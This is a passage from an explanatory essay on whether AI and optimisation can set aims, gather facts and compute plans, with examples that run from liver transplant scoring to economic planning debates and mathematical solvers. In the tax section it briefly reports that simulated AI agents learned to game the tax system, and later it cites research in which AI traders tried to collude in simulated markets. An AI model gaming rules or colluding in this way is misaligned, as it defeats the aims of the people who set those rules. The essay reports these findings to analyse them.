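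Waiting times changed as the scores would suggest. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that younger patients were now waiting 156 days longer. A liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that people under 40 could receive a liver through the score. In three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received livers by other routes. These figures show that young adults could get priority, but not that they were competing on equal terms.

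Officials also defended the aim itself. The organisation's chief nurse told BBC News that it must prevent deaths on the waiting list. The president of the British Transplantation Society said that any adjustment favouring one group would disadvantage another, which is true when the number of livers is fixed.

The evidence that the scheme has met its own aim is mixed. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. The share has ranged from 6 to 12% since, a period that includes the pandemic. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies showing that the scheme saves more lives than the old system, but suspect that the move from regional lists to a national one explains part of the gain.

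The objective is now under revision. In April 2025, seven patient organisations asked for the age weighting to be changed and for quality of life to count, in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). One patient quoted in it had, after two years of waiting, made a plan to end their life. A measure of survival leaves out this kind of suffering. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from that September, reports that the draft official review recommended refining the scheme's objectives, adding quality of life and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, wrote at the end of the year that the review was complete and implementation would follow.

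### How a wrong objective shows

Planning software can report that a plan breaks a constraint, but it doesn't warn that the objective is wrong, because the objective is the program's only standard for which plan is best. People have to look for other signs that the objective is wrong.

A useful test is to change one fact about a case and see whether the answer moves in a sensible direction. When researchers did this with the liver score, adding cancer to a patient's record raised the patient's predicted survival without a transplant. The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data, so the problem wasn't visible in either formula alone. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the score for most of the scheme's first three years, and the developers revised the score in 2022.

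The people who lose out may notice a problem before the experts do. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that explained the problem with the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Later, a patient named Sarah Meredith discovered how her age affected her chances by trying different inputs in a web app that calculates the score, which she could do without understanding the formula.

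It also helps to track a second measure that is not part of the objective, so that nobody is optimising it. The relief agency could visit a sample of patients a month after their consultations. If consultations quadruple but a smaller share of those patients are well, the target is wrong. Idle resources are another reason to re-examine the target. The plan with no depots leaves 60% of the truck-days unused, which might be right in a cholera outbreak, but the board should check that the weight reflects its priorities.

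These checks can reveal that an objective fails to capture what the people who set it wanted, but they cannot settle a dispute between people who want different things. The chief nurse wanted to prevent deaths on the list, while many young patients wanted decades of life and years of illness to count, and even perfect data would not remove that disagreement.

### Tax rates from a simulated economy

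Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tested whether AI could find a better balance between income equality and the incentive to work. An earlier paper on the same system, *The AI Economist* (2020), explains that more tax can make incomes more equal but can also discourage work. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward.

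In their simulated economy, AI agents with different skills gather materials, trade and build houses. Each agent is rewarded for money, with each extra coin worth less than the last, and penalised for work. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax year, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. Training is unstable because agents change their behaviour in response to new taxes, and the planner then has to adjust the taxes again. The researchers therefore exposed the agents to highly random taxes before the planner began to learn.

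They first tested the AI planner in a simpler economy in which each side makes a single decision. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived a formula for the best tax rates in that kind of economy, and the planner produced nearly the same rates. In one version of the larger economy, with four agents, the planner beat Saez's formula by 8% on one measure of welfare and 12% on another, even though the agents had learned to game the tax system. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers had searched for the setting that made Saez's formula perform best.

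The researchers chose both measures of success. One averages the agents' well-being, giving more weight to agents with low pre-tax incomes, and the other multiplies equality by productivity. If one policy yields productivity of 100 and equality of 0.5, and another yields 70 and 0.8, the products are 50 and 56. The second policy scores higher, but a government that cared only about output would choose the first. The planner found policies that scored well on these measures, but people had already set the trade-off between equality and output.

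Later work repeats this caution. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the tax policies depends on the choice of welfare measure and on the assumption that people can respond only through the actions in the model. Real taxpayers have other options, such as emigrating or hiring accountants. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to the original project, says that it does not endorse using the policies learned in its simulation for actual policymaking.

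### A rule that people voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) went further in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* and used people's votes to set the objective. They used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. Each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players can keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grows by 60% before being paid out. If the fund is split equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so each player does better by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others contribute.

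The question was how to share out the fund. The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A second AI system then learned a payout rule that won as many of these virtual players' votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played for real money under that rule and under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for another round.

| Rival rule | How it pays out | Vote for the AI's rule |
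|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |

The AI's rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, which helped those who started with little. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to compete against the AI, paying them £2 for each vote they won, and 63.3% of a new group preferred the AI's rule. With only an hour's training, these players are fairly weak stand-ins for people who design taxes or pensions for a living. Where starting wealth was most unequal, the AI's rule had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian one.

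In another experiment, the researchers replaced the imitation players with model players trained simply to maximise their own winnings. The resulting rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. It failed with real people because the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the original rule. The AI had optimised its rule well for the model players' votes, but those votes were a poor proxy for human votes.

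Democratic AI is better evidence than the AI Economist that a machine can help to choose aims, since nobody specified how much equality it should trade for output. But Koster and colleagues decided that the majority should win. The rival rule received more than 45% of the votes in their closest contest, and a different standard, such as the earnings of the worst-off player, might have produced a different winner. The richest player in the game could also punish an unfair rule by withholding coins, which a patient who loses out under a liver score cannot do.

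### Learning aims from choices

Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours the values that are easiest to calculate. Years of life are easy to add up, but no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for having drunk alcohol, so such considerations tend to drop out. This argument is more careful than the one some people make, that values cannot be computed and so the top decision has to stay with humans. Narayanan and colleagues do not oppose maximising total benefit, but they think a society should adopt that aim through a democratic process, not because software can easily calculate it.

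The strict version of the claim is hard to defend, because every allocation gives people weights, whether or not anyone writes them down. Doctors used to make transplant decisions with little formal reasoning or accountability. Automating the system forced its designers to state their criteria, which allowed patients to find the five-year limit and object to it.

Supporters of a larger role for AI can also point out that human institutions routinely pursue proxies. CSET observes that bureaucracies reduce reality to entries on forms and markets reduce it to prices, much as computers reduce it to data. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideally wise leader. But societies have added auditors, inspectors and judges to deal with the failures of bureaucracies and markets, so the comparison also supports supervising AI. An AI given a bad target may also do more damage than a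 clerk would, because it may follow the target perfectly where the clerk would follow it half-heartedly.

AI could try to avoid bad targets by inferring aims from people's choices. If the relief agency's director picks 14 clinics and 18 depots, a machine can work out that the director probably values a patient at between 0.6 and 3.6 times a person fed. But choices reflect mistakes as well as values. The logistics officer who estimated by eye chose 12 clinics and 19 depots, a plan that is among the best only if a patient counts for exactly 0.6 of a person fed. A machine that assumed the officer had optimised perfectly would conclude that he cared less about the sick, when he had only estimated instead of calculating. To avoid this error, it would need a realistic model of how people make mistakes, or it would have to ask him.

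Even a machine that could read everyone's values correctly would need a rule for combining them. Suppose the agency's donors think a patient should count five times as much as a person fed, and the villagers think a patient should count twice as much. If the two groups' views count equally, the average is 3.5 and the depots stay open. If the donors' view counts double because they pay for the trucks, the average is 4 and the depots close.

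## Getting the facts a plan needs

Once the board has settled its aim, one wrong figure in its table can still spoil the plan. The relief agency's table allows 3 nurse-days for each clinic. But each clinic might really need 4, because the nearest working refrigerator is in another town and a nurse loses a day fetching vaccines. The plan of 14 clinics and 18 depots would then take 14 × 4 + 18 = 74 nurse-days, and the agency has only 60. The best plan it could carry out would be 10 clinics and 20 depots, which would help 1,700 people instead of 1,780.

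The agency reaches 1,700 people only if it learns the true figure in time. If it has already opened the 18 depots, it has 42 nurse-days left, enough for ten and a half clinics, and it helps 1,605 people. If it opened the 14 clinics first, it has nurses for just 4 depots and helps 940. Sending somebody to watch a clinic for a day might have prevented this, but a faster computer would not have, because 14 clinics and 18 depots is the right answer for the figures in the table. Even when the depots open first, knowing the true figure would have let the agency help 95 more people, about as many as seven extra truck-days would.

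The agency soon notices this mistake because the clinics run short of nurses. The opposite mistake, overstating what a clinic needs, can go unnoticed for years. If the table lists 4 nurse-days per clinic when each needs only 3, the agency opens 10 clinics and 20 depots and everything runs smoothly, but 10 nurse-days go unused and 80 people go without help. Clinic staff who enjoy the slack have little reason to report it.

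### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner could get such figures right for a whole country. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued that if the community owns all the goods that producers use, such as coal, machines and rails, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Officials planning a new railway could list the iron, coal and labour it would use and the transport costs it would save, but they would have no common unit for comparing the two. They would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but not the cheapest way to produce them.

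The relief agency worked out that a truck-day was worth 13 people helped without ever selling one, which looks like a counterexample. Mises allowed that officials might value a resource by working out what they would lose without it, which is nearly the definition of a shadow price, but he denied that they could convert such values into money prices. In its small problem, the agency can measure value in people helped instead of money. To do the same for a country, planners would need one agreed objective and a correct figure for what every workshop uses to make each of its products.

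In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed a way to do without most of those figures. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* says that under Lange's "market socialism", the government would own major industries and a central planning board would set prices. In a passage reproduced in the quotation collection Quotewise, Lange proposes that the board start with random prices and let managers, consumers and workers respond to them. It would then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over.

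The method works well on the relief agency. Suppose the board pays site managers one point for each person helped and charges them 10 points for a truck-day and 10 for a nurse-day. At those prices, a depot costs 50 points and earns 60, so managers ask for more depots than the trucks can supply. The board raises the price of truck-days and, because nurses stand idle, lowers the price of nurse-days. Both kinds of site break even at the shadow prices, which are 13 points for a truck-day and 8 for a nurse-day.

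Now suppose a clinic needs 4 nurse-days, and the managers know this but the board doesn't. At prices of 13 for a truck-day and 8 for a nurse-day, a clinic costs 58 points and earns 50, so managers stop opening clinics. Nurses stand idle again, and the board cuts their price. Both kinds of site now break even only at about 13.6 for a truck-day and 5.7 for a nurse-day, and these prices fit the correct plan of 10 clinics and 20 depots. The board doesn't need to know about the refrigerator to find them. It might overshoot on the way, and since managers who break even don't care how many sites they open, it would still have to adjust the number of clinics and depots until nothing ran short.

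Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, agreed that finding the best use of resources is a matter of pure logic once somebody has all the facts. His claim, now called the *knowledge problem*, is that no one person ever has them all, because they are dispersed and partly unspoken. His examples were an idle machine, a worker with an unused skill, and the half-empty cargo ships from which a shipper makes a living. Such facts change from day to day. They also get lost on the way to the centre, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. The agency's "nurse-day", for example, counts a midwife who speaks the local language the same as a new arrival who needs an interpreter.

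Hayek thought prices solved most of this problem. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Tens of thousands of people then use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek compared these people to an engineer who watches a few dials instead of the whole machine.

Lange's board also uses prices, so the dispute between them is partly about speed. A baker can halve the price of yesterday's muffins at noon, but a board responsible for millions of prices would struggle to keep up. The dispute is also about motives, because a salaried manager may not bother to look for a cheaper supplier. Lange's last reply addressed speed but not motives. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* quotes him proposing to put the equations on a computer and get the answer "in less than a second". Somebody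 would still have to find the facts that go into the equations, such as whether a clinic takes 3 nurse-days or 4.

Hayek's argument is weaker for strategic decisions than for daily ones. He said that users of tin don't need to know why it has become scarce. That is true of a firm buying next month's supply. A firm about to spend ten years' profits on a factory that doesn't use tin needs to know whether a strike or an exhausted mine caused the shortage, but today's price is the same in both cases. An AI that had read every mining survey could be very useful there, though it could be just as useful to a private firm as to a planning board.

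### Chile's Cybersyn

According to Martinelli, Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile was the first to launch a computerised system for running a national economy, in 1972. Stafford Beer, a British specialist in cybernetics (the study of communication and control), helped with the system, which was called Cybersyn. *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, an article by Martinez for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, describes a design in which factories would send production data to a central network and planners would monitor the economy from an operations room full of screens. Telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages, linked the factories to the planners. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and to direct the trucks still running. The military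 coup of September 1973 ended the project.

Cybersyn was mostly a way of reporting and responding, so it can't prove that a computer could plan an economy. Officials could spot a problem at a factory from a drop in its output, but they couldn't tell from that drop whether the country should make fewer tractors and more buses. Cybersyn's use during the strike shows that quick messages help in an emergency, when everyone knows that food has to keep moving. Nobody compared it with a market doing the same work. Chile still had shops, wages and imports with prices, so Cybersyn never had to replace them.

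Soldiers stopped Cybersyn before anybody could find out whether it worked, so its end does not prove that planning fails either. Better computers alone would not have made it a fair test, because the system relied on what factories reported. If a factory manager had reported 500 finished tractors when 50 had no engines, the screens in the operations room would still have shown 500.

### Moving knowledge to headquarters

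In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the case that AI weakens Hayek's argument. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running cafés in a chain. They ask who should own the shops and ovens, and so have the final say over their use. A contract can't specify effort such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so people make that effort only if they expect to share in the gains. Ownership increases their share by strengthening their bargaining position.

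Two numbers decide the matter. The coordination gain, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. Central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

The condition comes from how the model divides the profits. Each party receives the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join the business. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what one café earns alone. In a sixth, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In the remaining third, the manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference. If extra effort is worth 1 in a partnership between headquarters and a single café, the first two cases give the manager λ/6 under central ownership and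 1/6 + α/2 under local ownership. Central ownership gives the manager more when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. By this comparison, a manager who could realise a fifth of the value alone should keep the café unless λ is above 1.6, and one who could realise half should keep it unless λ is above 2.5. Central ownership can sometimes be better below these thresholds too, because it also makes headquarters work harder.

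All this assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager. If only the manager knows the local customers, and the café is useless without that knowledge, headquarters gains nothing from owning it. Central ownership then discourages the managers without encouraging headquarters, so local ownership is always better. This is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes the result by recording what managers know, so that the knowledge can move to headquarters along with the ovens and the condition above applies again.

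They describe how AI can get the facts a plan needs by reading old paper records, learning experts' skills from transcripts and eye movements, and finding patterns that no person could have listed. Walmart's analysts can now use sales data to discover a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream, which once only a shopkeeper might have known about.

Headquarters also has to be able to use all this knowledge. With *N* sites, of which headquarters can coordinate only *K*, the condition for central ownership becomes

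λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 sites and an α of 0.2, λ has to be above about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 sites, but only above about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. More computing raises *K*, which weakens this part of the case for local control.

The model's assumptions somewhat favor headquarters. The version with many sites treats them all as equally valuable and gives every combination of them the same coordination gain. It also assumes that a manager either can or can't hand over knowledge, which leaves out managers who hand over a false version. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention other reasons to keep decisions local, including rare cases with little data, reactions too fast for a distant controller, and periods of turbulence. They expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but their argument could also support more local control. If AI can give local staff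 the knowledge headquarters has, a nurse in a remote clinic could check the whole supply network and make decisions that used to need a call to the capital.

Zou, who thinks Hayek's argument survives, says Daron Acemoglu also suggests that AI may reduce the advantage of local people and revive some forms of planning.

The best examples of the shift are older than today's AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that managers were responsible for executing the plan, not for planning. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide which items each store would stock. Both companies show that a head office with good data can take over small daily decisions that Hayek would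 have left to the person on the spot.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence, because chains also grow by buying in bulk and taking over rivals, and a huge company can still let its branches make their own decisions.

### Why planning inside firms is weaker evidence than it looks

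Walmart can plan for thousands of stores, which raises the question of whether a government with better AI could plan for a country. The legal scholar Edward Parson (2020), in *Max*, describes such companies and their supplier networks as large islands of planning. They show that central planning can work even when an organisation has more sites than one person can visit.

But a company gets many of its facts from the markets around it. When Walmart plans a delivery, it knows what diesel and a driver's time cost, because thousands of other firms are bidding for them too. Mises argued in 1920 that the departments of a large firm can keep separate accounts only because dealings outside the firm set prices for the labour and materials they use. City-owned companies had the same advantage, and could also copy improvements they saw in private ones.

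Sinclair Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that planning inside a firm works only while outside markets supply price signals, and that AI doesn't change this. He expects AI to produce more planning, but not necessarily better planning.

Firms also have an easier job than governments. A retailer can drop a product that loses money or leave a town where nobody shops, but a government has to keep serving all its provinces. The planners we see are mostly the good ones, since firms that plan badly enough go bankrupt. A national planner with no competitors could go on for decades without anybody knowing how much better another plan would have been.

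Planners can do without market prices for some goods. Firms make half-finished parts that nobody outside buys or sells, and their managers get by with estimates. A planned economy could also use world prices for oil and wheat, as long as other countries kept their markets. No company has yet tested how many prices planners can do without, because every company buys from and sells to others.

### Which facts more computing could supply

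The word "knowledge" covers several different problems, and more computing helps with some much more than with others.

| Obstacle | Example at the relief agency | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded the fact | A nurse spends a day fetching vaccines | Sensors and records, with AI to search them |
| The person who knows it can't put it into words | A driver can tell that a checkpoint is about to turn hostile | AI that learns from many recorded examples |
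| The fact doesn't exist until people trade | What villagers would pay for space on a truck returning empty | A real offer to real customers |
| Somebody gains by misreporting it | A manager asks for 4 nurse-days and needs 3 | Independent checks, and rules that make honesty pay |

Unrecorded facts are where AI can help most. A language model could read a year of messages between clinics and notice that a nurse is away every Tuesday. It could also estimate missing figures from related ones, such as the number of patients from the quantity of bandages used. But something has to leave a trace first, and recording takes time. If each clinic spends a tenth of a nurse-day on forms, 14 clinics spend 1.4 nurse-days, enough to help about 11 people. (Some simulations of management build this in by charging an agent for information.)

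Knowledge that people can't put into words is less of a barrier than it used to be. Nobody can state all the rules for recognising a face, but machines learned to recognise faces from examples. The driver's sense of danger is harder to copy because there are so few examples. He may have seen three checkpoints turn hostile in his life, and no camera recorded them.

Sinclair Davidson goes further, arguing that AI can have information but not knowledge, which people discover by acting with a purpose in a particular situation. If, by definition, only human action can produce knowledge, no evidence about AI could count against him. His argument is more useful as a warning that a system trained on past choices may be badly wrong about a situation nobody has faced before.

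This matters most for facts that trading creates. The agency's trucks return empty from the villages, and in a survey the villagers might say they would pay a dollar to ride to town. If the agency sells the space, it may find that few people want to go but many will pay three dollars to send a goat to market. No computer could have looked this up beforehand, because the villagers had never considered it. An AI might have guessed it, but prediction is not discovery, as Zou says, and only an offer would show whether the guess was right.

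Martinelli uses such cases to make a stronger claim. He calls an agent "reactive" if it can work out how to reach a given goal, and "proactive" if it can generate new goals of its own. Entrepreneurs are proactive and drive the market by discovering what people want and inventing ways to supply it. A planned economy abolishes them, and Martinelli argues that neither AI nor a government body can take their place. He concludes that central planning is impossible in principle, however powerful the AI.

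The claim that no AI could be proactive is doubtful. An AI that notices the empty trucks, thinks of goats and sets out to start a service would seem to meet his definition. Testing the idea is harder to replace than coming up with it, because an entrepreneur has to persuade people who are free to refuse, and loses money if they do. An AI planner could run the same test by offering the service in five villages at five prices, but it would be using a market to get its facts.

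Martinelli also sets an odd standard for success, which is that a planner must give each person in a town of 1,000 the exact car, or other purchase, that the person would have chosen in a free market. No planner can do better than the market by that standard, because the market's outcome is defined as the right answer. A planner that gave the town cleaner air and slightly less appealing cars would count as a failure.

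Computing helps least with misreporting, because the person who has the fact is working against the person who wants it. For each unneeded nurse-day that a clinic manager claims, the agency can help 8 fewer people. An AI could catch a single manager who pads the figures by comparing clinics, or by checking staff numbers against the medicine they use. But the comparison reveals nothing if every manager pads by the same amount. The agency can make things worse if it cuts the allowance of any clinic that manages with fewer nurses, since staff will learn to always use their full allowance.

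Well-designed rules can do more by removing managers' reason to lie. Suppose the agency has a truck free for one day and gives its managers budgets of points to bid for it. The highest bidder gets the truck but pays only the second-highest bid. If the truck is worth 20 points to a manager and her strongest rival bids 15, she wins and pays 15 whether she bids 20 or 30. If the rival bids 25, she could win by bidding 30, but she would pay 25 points for something worth 20 to her. She can never gain by lying about what the truck is worth to her. A clerk could run this auction by hand, and it works because managers pay from budgets they care about and don't agree on their bids in advance.

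Replacing the managers with AIs would not necessarily solve the problem. An essay on a University at Buffalo site cites research by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which AI traders tried to collude in simulated stock markets. The essay also argues that a planning AI would have to track what all the other AIs in the economy do and think. As the planner gets better tools, the people and companies it plans for will get them too, and some will use them to work out which figures to report.

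### Max, a planner with unlimited computing

Parson's thought experiment separates the problem of getting facts from the problem of computing. He imagines an AI called Max that runs the economy and can carry out any calculation it needs at no cost. People still choose what to buy, many still work, goods are still scarce and firms still exist. He then considers three versions of Max.

Like an old-fashioned planner, Quantity Max tells every firm what it will receive and what it must produce. Its sums always balance, but managers still have private information and interests of their own. They can lower quality, skim off supplies or mistreat their workers where Max can't detect it. Parson thinks no advance in computing would fix this weakness, which hampered real planned economies.

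Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide what to do, much like Lange's board. Managers can keep some of the profit, so they have a reason to look for cheaper materials and better methods. But to calculate the right prices, Max would need data on every resource, production method and preference in the economy. Parson calls data "the weakest and most troublesome link" in his chain of assumptions. Max could avoid most of this work by letting people trade and using the resulting prices.

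That leads to the version Parson prefers, Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm other people. Buyers and sellers agree on prices as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to each sale. If a truck journey does $5 of damage to the health of people along the road, Max adds $5 to its price. The shipper decides whether the journey is still worth making, and Max doesn't need data on what is in the truck.

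This is a more convincing role for AI than replacing the market, because it uses traders' knowledge and corrects something they have little reason to correct themselves. *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, published by the pro-market site Human Progress, objects that Parson and other recent supporters of AI planning overlook how property, prices and profit generate information. Pigovian Max keeps all three and changes only what people pay, so the objection seems fairer against another of the article's targets, computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis's proposal for data hubs and AI schedulers to guide resource allocation.

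Max would still have to find out that the damage is $5. No market sets a price for the harm smoke does to other people, so Max has no price to copy. If it asks, the villagers have a reason to exaggerate the damage and the trucking company has a reason to play it down. Mises noticed a similar gap in 1920, when he wrote that someone calculating the cost of a waterworks could not include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil. An AI with air sensors and hospital records would probably estimate the damage more accurately than a tax office that charges the same duty on every litre of diesel, whether a truck burns it in a desert or outside a school.

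## Computing the plan when the rules are fixed

Even if the relief agency has settled its aim and every figure in its table is right, it still has to find the best plan. Machines do this far better than people, and much of that advantage comes from *solvers*, programs that search for the best plan once somebody has written down an objective and constraints. Most solvers use decades-old mathematical methods that do not learn from data, so they are not what most people now mean by AI.

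### How a solver finds the best plan

The simplex method solves linear programs, such as the agency's table of clinics and depots, by repeatedly moving from one corner of the shape formed by the possible plans to a better adjacent corner. In *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) credit the American mathematician George Dantzig with developing the method in 1947. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed a method for similar problems in 1939, but it remained unknown until 1959.

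On the agency's table, the method works like this:

1. It starts with no clinics and no depots. A depot helps 60 people and a clinic 50, so it adds depots until the trucks run out. The agency now has 25 depots and helps 1,500 people.
2. A clinic needs half as many truck-days as a depot, so the agency can open a clinic by giving up half a depot. That helps 50 people and costs 30. The method keeps swapping until the nurses run out, at 14 clinics and 18 depots, which help 1,780 people.
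3. Another clinic would now need three nurse-days, which means closing three depots. That would help 50 people and cost 180, so the method stops.

It can safely stop there because the shape has no dents. If no neighbouring corner is better, no other plan is better either.

Large problems have too many corners to check every one. Mathematicians have built examples in which the simplex method takes an enormous number of steps, but on practical problems it usually takes a manageable number. Many solvers also use interior-point methods, which move through the middle of the shape instead of following its edges. Some solvers run both methods at once and take whichever answer comes first.

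Yes-or-no choices need another method, because half a hospital wing is no use to anybody. Suppose the agency has $100,000 and five projects, each of which it must fund in full or not at all:

| Project | Cost | People helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital wing | $60,000 | 900 |
| Boreholes | $50,000 | 570 |
| Vaccination round | $40,000 | 440 |
| School meals | $30,000 | 240 |
| Radio campaign | $20,000 | 140 |

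There are 32 combinations of projects. A method called *branch-and-bound* can find the best one without checking them all. It begins by solving an easier problem, in which the agency may fund part of a project. The best plan for that problem is to fund the hospital wing and 80% of the boreholes, which would help 1,356 people. No plan that funds only whole projects can help more people than that, because the easier problem allows all of those plans too.

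The solver then splits the problem into two cases. If the agency rejects the boreholes, the best plan is the hospital wing and the vaccination round, which help 1,340 people. Both projects are fully funded, so the agency could carry out this plan. If the agency funds the boreholes, it has $50,000 left, enough for five-sixths of the hospital wing, and it helps at most 1,320 people. That is fewer than 1,340, so the solver can discard all 16 combinations that include the boreholes without checking any of them.

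An agency in a hurry could have stopped the solver before it checked plans that fund the boreholes. It would have had a plan that helps 1,340 people and proof that no plan helps more than 1,356. The difference, about 1.2% here, is called the *gap*. A good manager or a language model might suggest the same two projects in seconds, but neither would automatically supply a gap, so the agency wouldn't know whether it was worth looking further. Huang and colleagues note that on large problems users often settle for a good plan because proving it is the best would take too long.

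Solvers can also add constraints, called *cutting planes*, that rule out partial plans without ruling out any real ones. The hospital wing and the boreholes together cost $110,000, so the agency can fund at most one of them. If the solver adds that constraint at the start, the easier problem's best plan is the hospital wing and the vaccination round, and the solver doesn't need to split anything.

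### Better algorithms and faster machines

To measure how much of solvers' progress came from better algorithms, Koch, Berthold and colleagues ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same modern computer, and separately estimated how much faster computers had become (*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, 2022).

| | Faster computers | Better algorithms | Together |
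|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 20 times | 9 times | 180 times |
| Problems with yes-or-no or whole-number choices | 20 times | 50 times | 1,000 times |

The figure of 50 leaves out the most impressive gains, because it covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. In one set of 240 test problems, there were 149 that none of the old solvers could solve in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took less than two minutes on each of these. More computing time would have helped the old solvers little, since extending their runs from two hours to 24 solved only 14 more problems across the tests.

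This is some of the best evidence that algorithms can keep improving when computers do not. But Koch and colleagues also found signs of diminishing returns. Each new idea tends to help with a smaller share of problems, and five problems from a 2003 collection remained unsolved despite a lot of effort.

Other estimates are much larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speed-up from better software between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware, or roughly 700,000-fold overall. These estimates include the 1990s, when developers were still catching up with decades of theory. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes an almost tenfold gain from one release that introduced cutting planes and some supporting features.

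The reported speed-up also depends on how researchers measure it. Koch and colleagues showed that they could report a speed-up of anywhere from 37 to 8,125 times on one set of problems by changing the time limit and the penalty for failing to finish. So a claim that solvers are hundreds of thousands of times faster is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted the problems that the old solvers couldn't solve.

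Solvers can now handle very large plans. The largest practical linear program in one developer's collection has more than 200 million variables and takes the solver about an hour and a half. Lange was too optimistic about how quickly a computer could solve a planned economy's equations, but solving them is no longer the most obvious obstacle to his plan.

So far, learned AI has mainly assisted conventional solvers. Developers have trained neural networks to propose plans directly, but Huang and colleagues report that those plans vary in quality. They see more promise in using networks inside branch-and-bound, for example to choose which project to split on next. A bad choice makes the search longer, but the solver can still prove how good its final plan is. The gains often disappear on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and networks trained on small problems perform poorly on large ones.

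Conventional solvers have a similar weakness. Their developers tune them on public test problems, and Huang and colleagues warn that a solver that does well on those may do worse on a company's own problems. They advise companies to try several solvers on their own problems before buying one.

### Solvers and learned rules at work

Kidney exchange shows why a good search matters even when each choice is simple. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position. Suppose there are four patient-donor pairs, A to D, and the possible swaps are A with B, B with C, and C with D. If a coordinator first swaps B with C, two patients get transplants, and A and D are left without a match. Swapping A with B and C with D gives all four patients a transplant. With hundreds of pairs, and swaps that can involve three or more pairs, nobody could reliably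 find the best set by eye, so national schemes use optimisation software. Electricity grid operators use similar software to decide which power stations to start for the next day.

Google's data centres are a newer case, where a large language model did help. The problem is deciding which machine should run each computing job. Suppose a machine has 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A large job needs 2 processors and 6 gigabytes, and a small one needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes. Two of each fill the machine exactly, but four small jobs use all the processors and leave 8 gigabytes that no job can use. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* calls such leftovers "stranded resources".

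AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a better rule for placing the jobs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, a program that scores code. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes.

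According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the resulting rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is the company's own figure. On a million machines, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000 more. The percentage is small, probably because Google's engineers had already worked hard on the problem.

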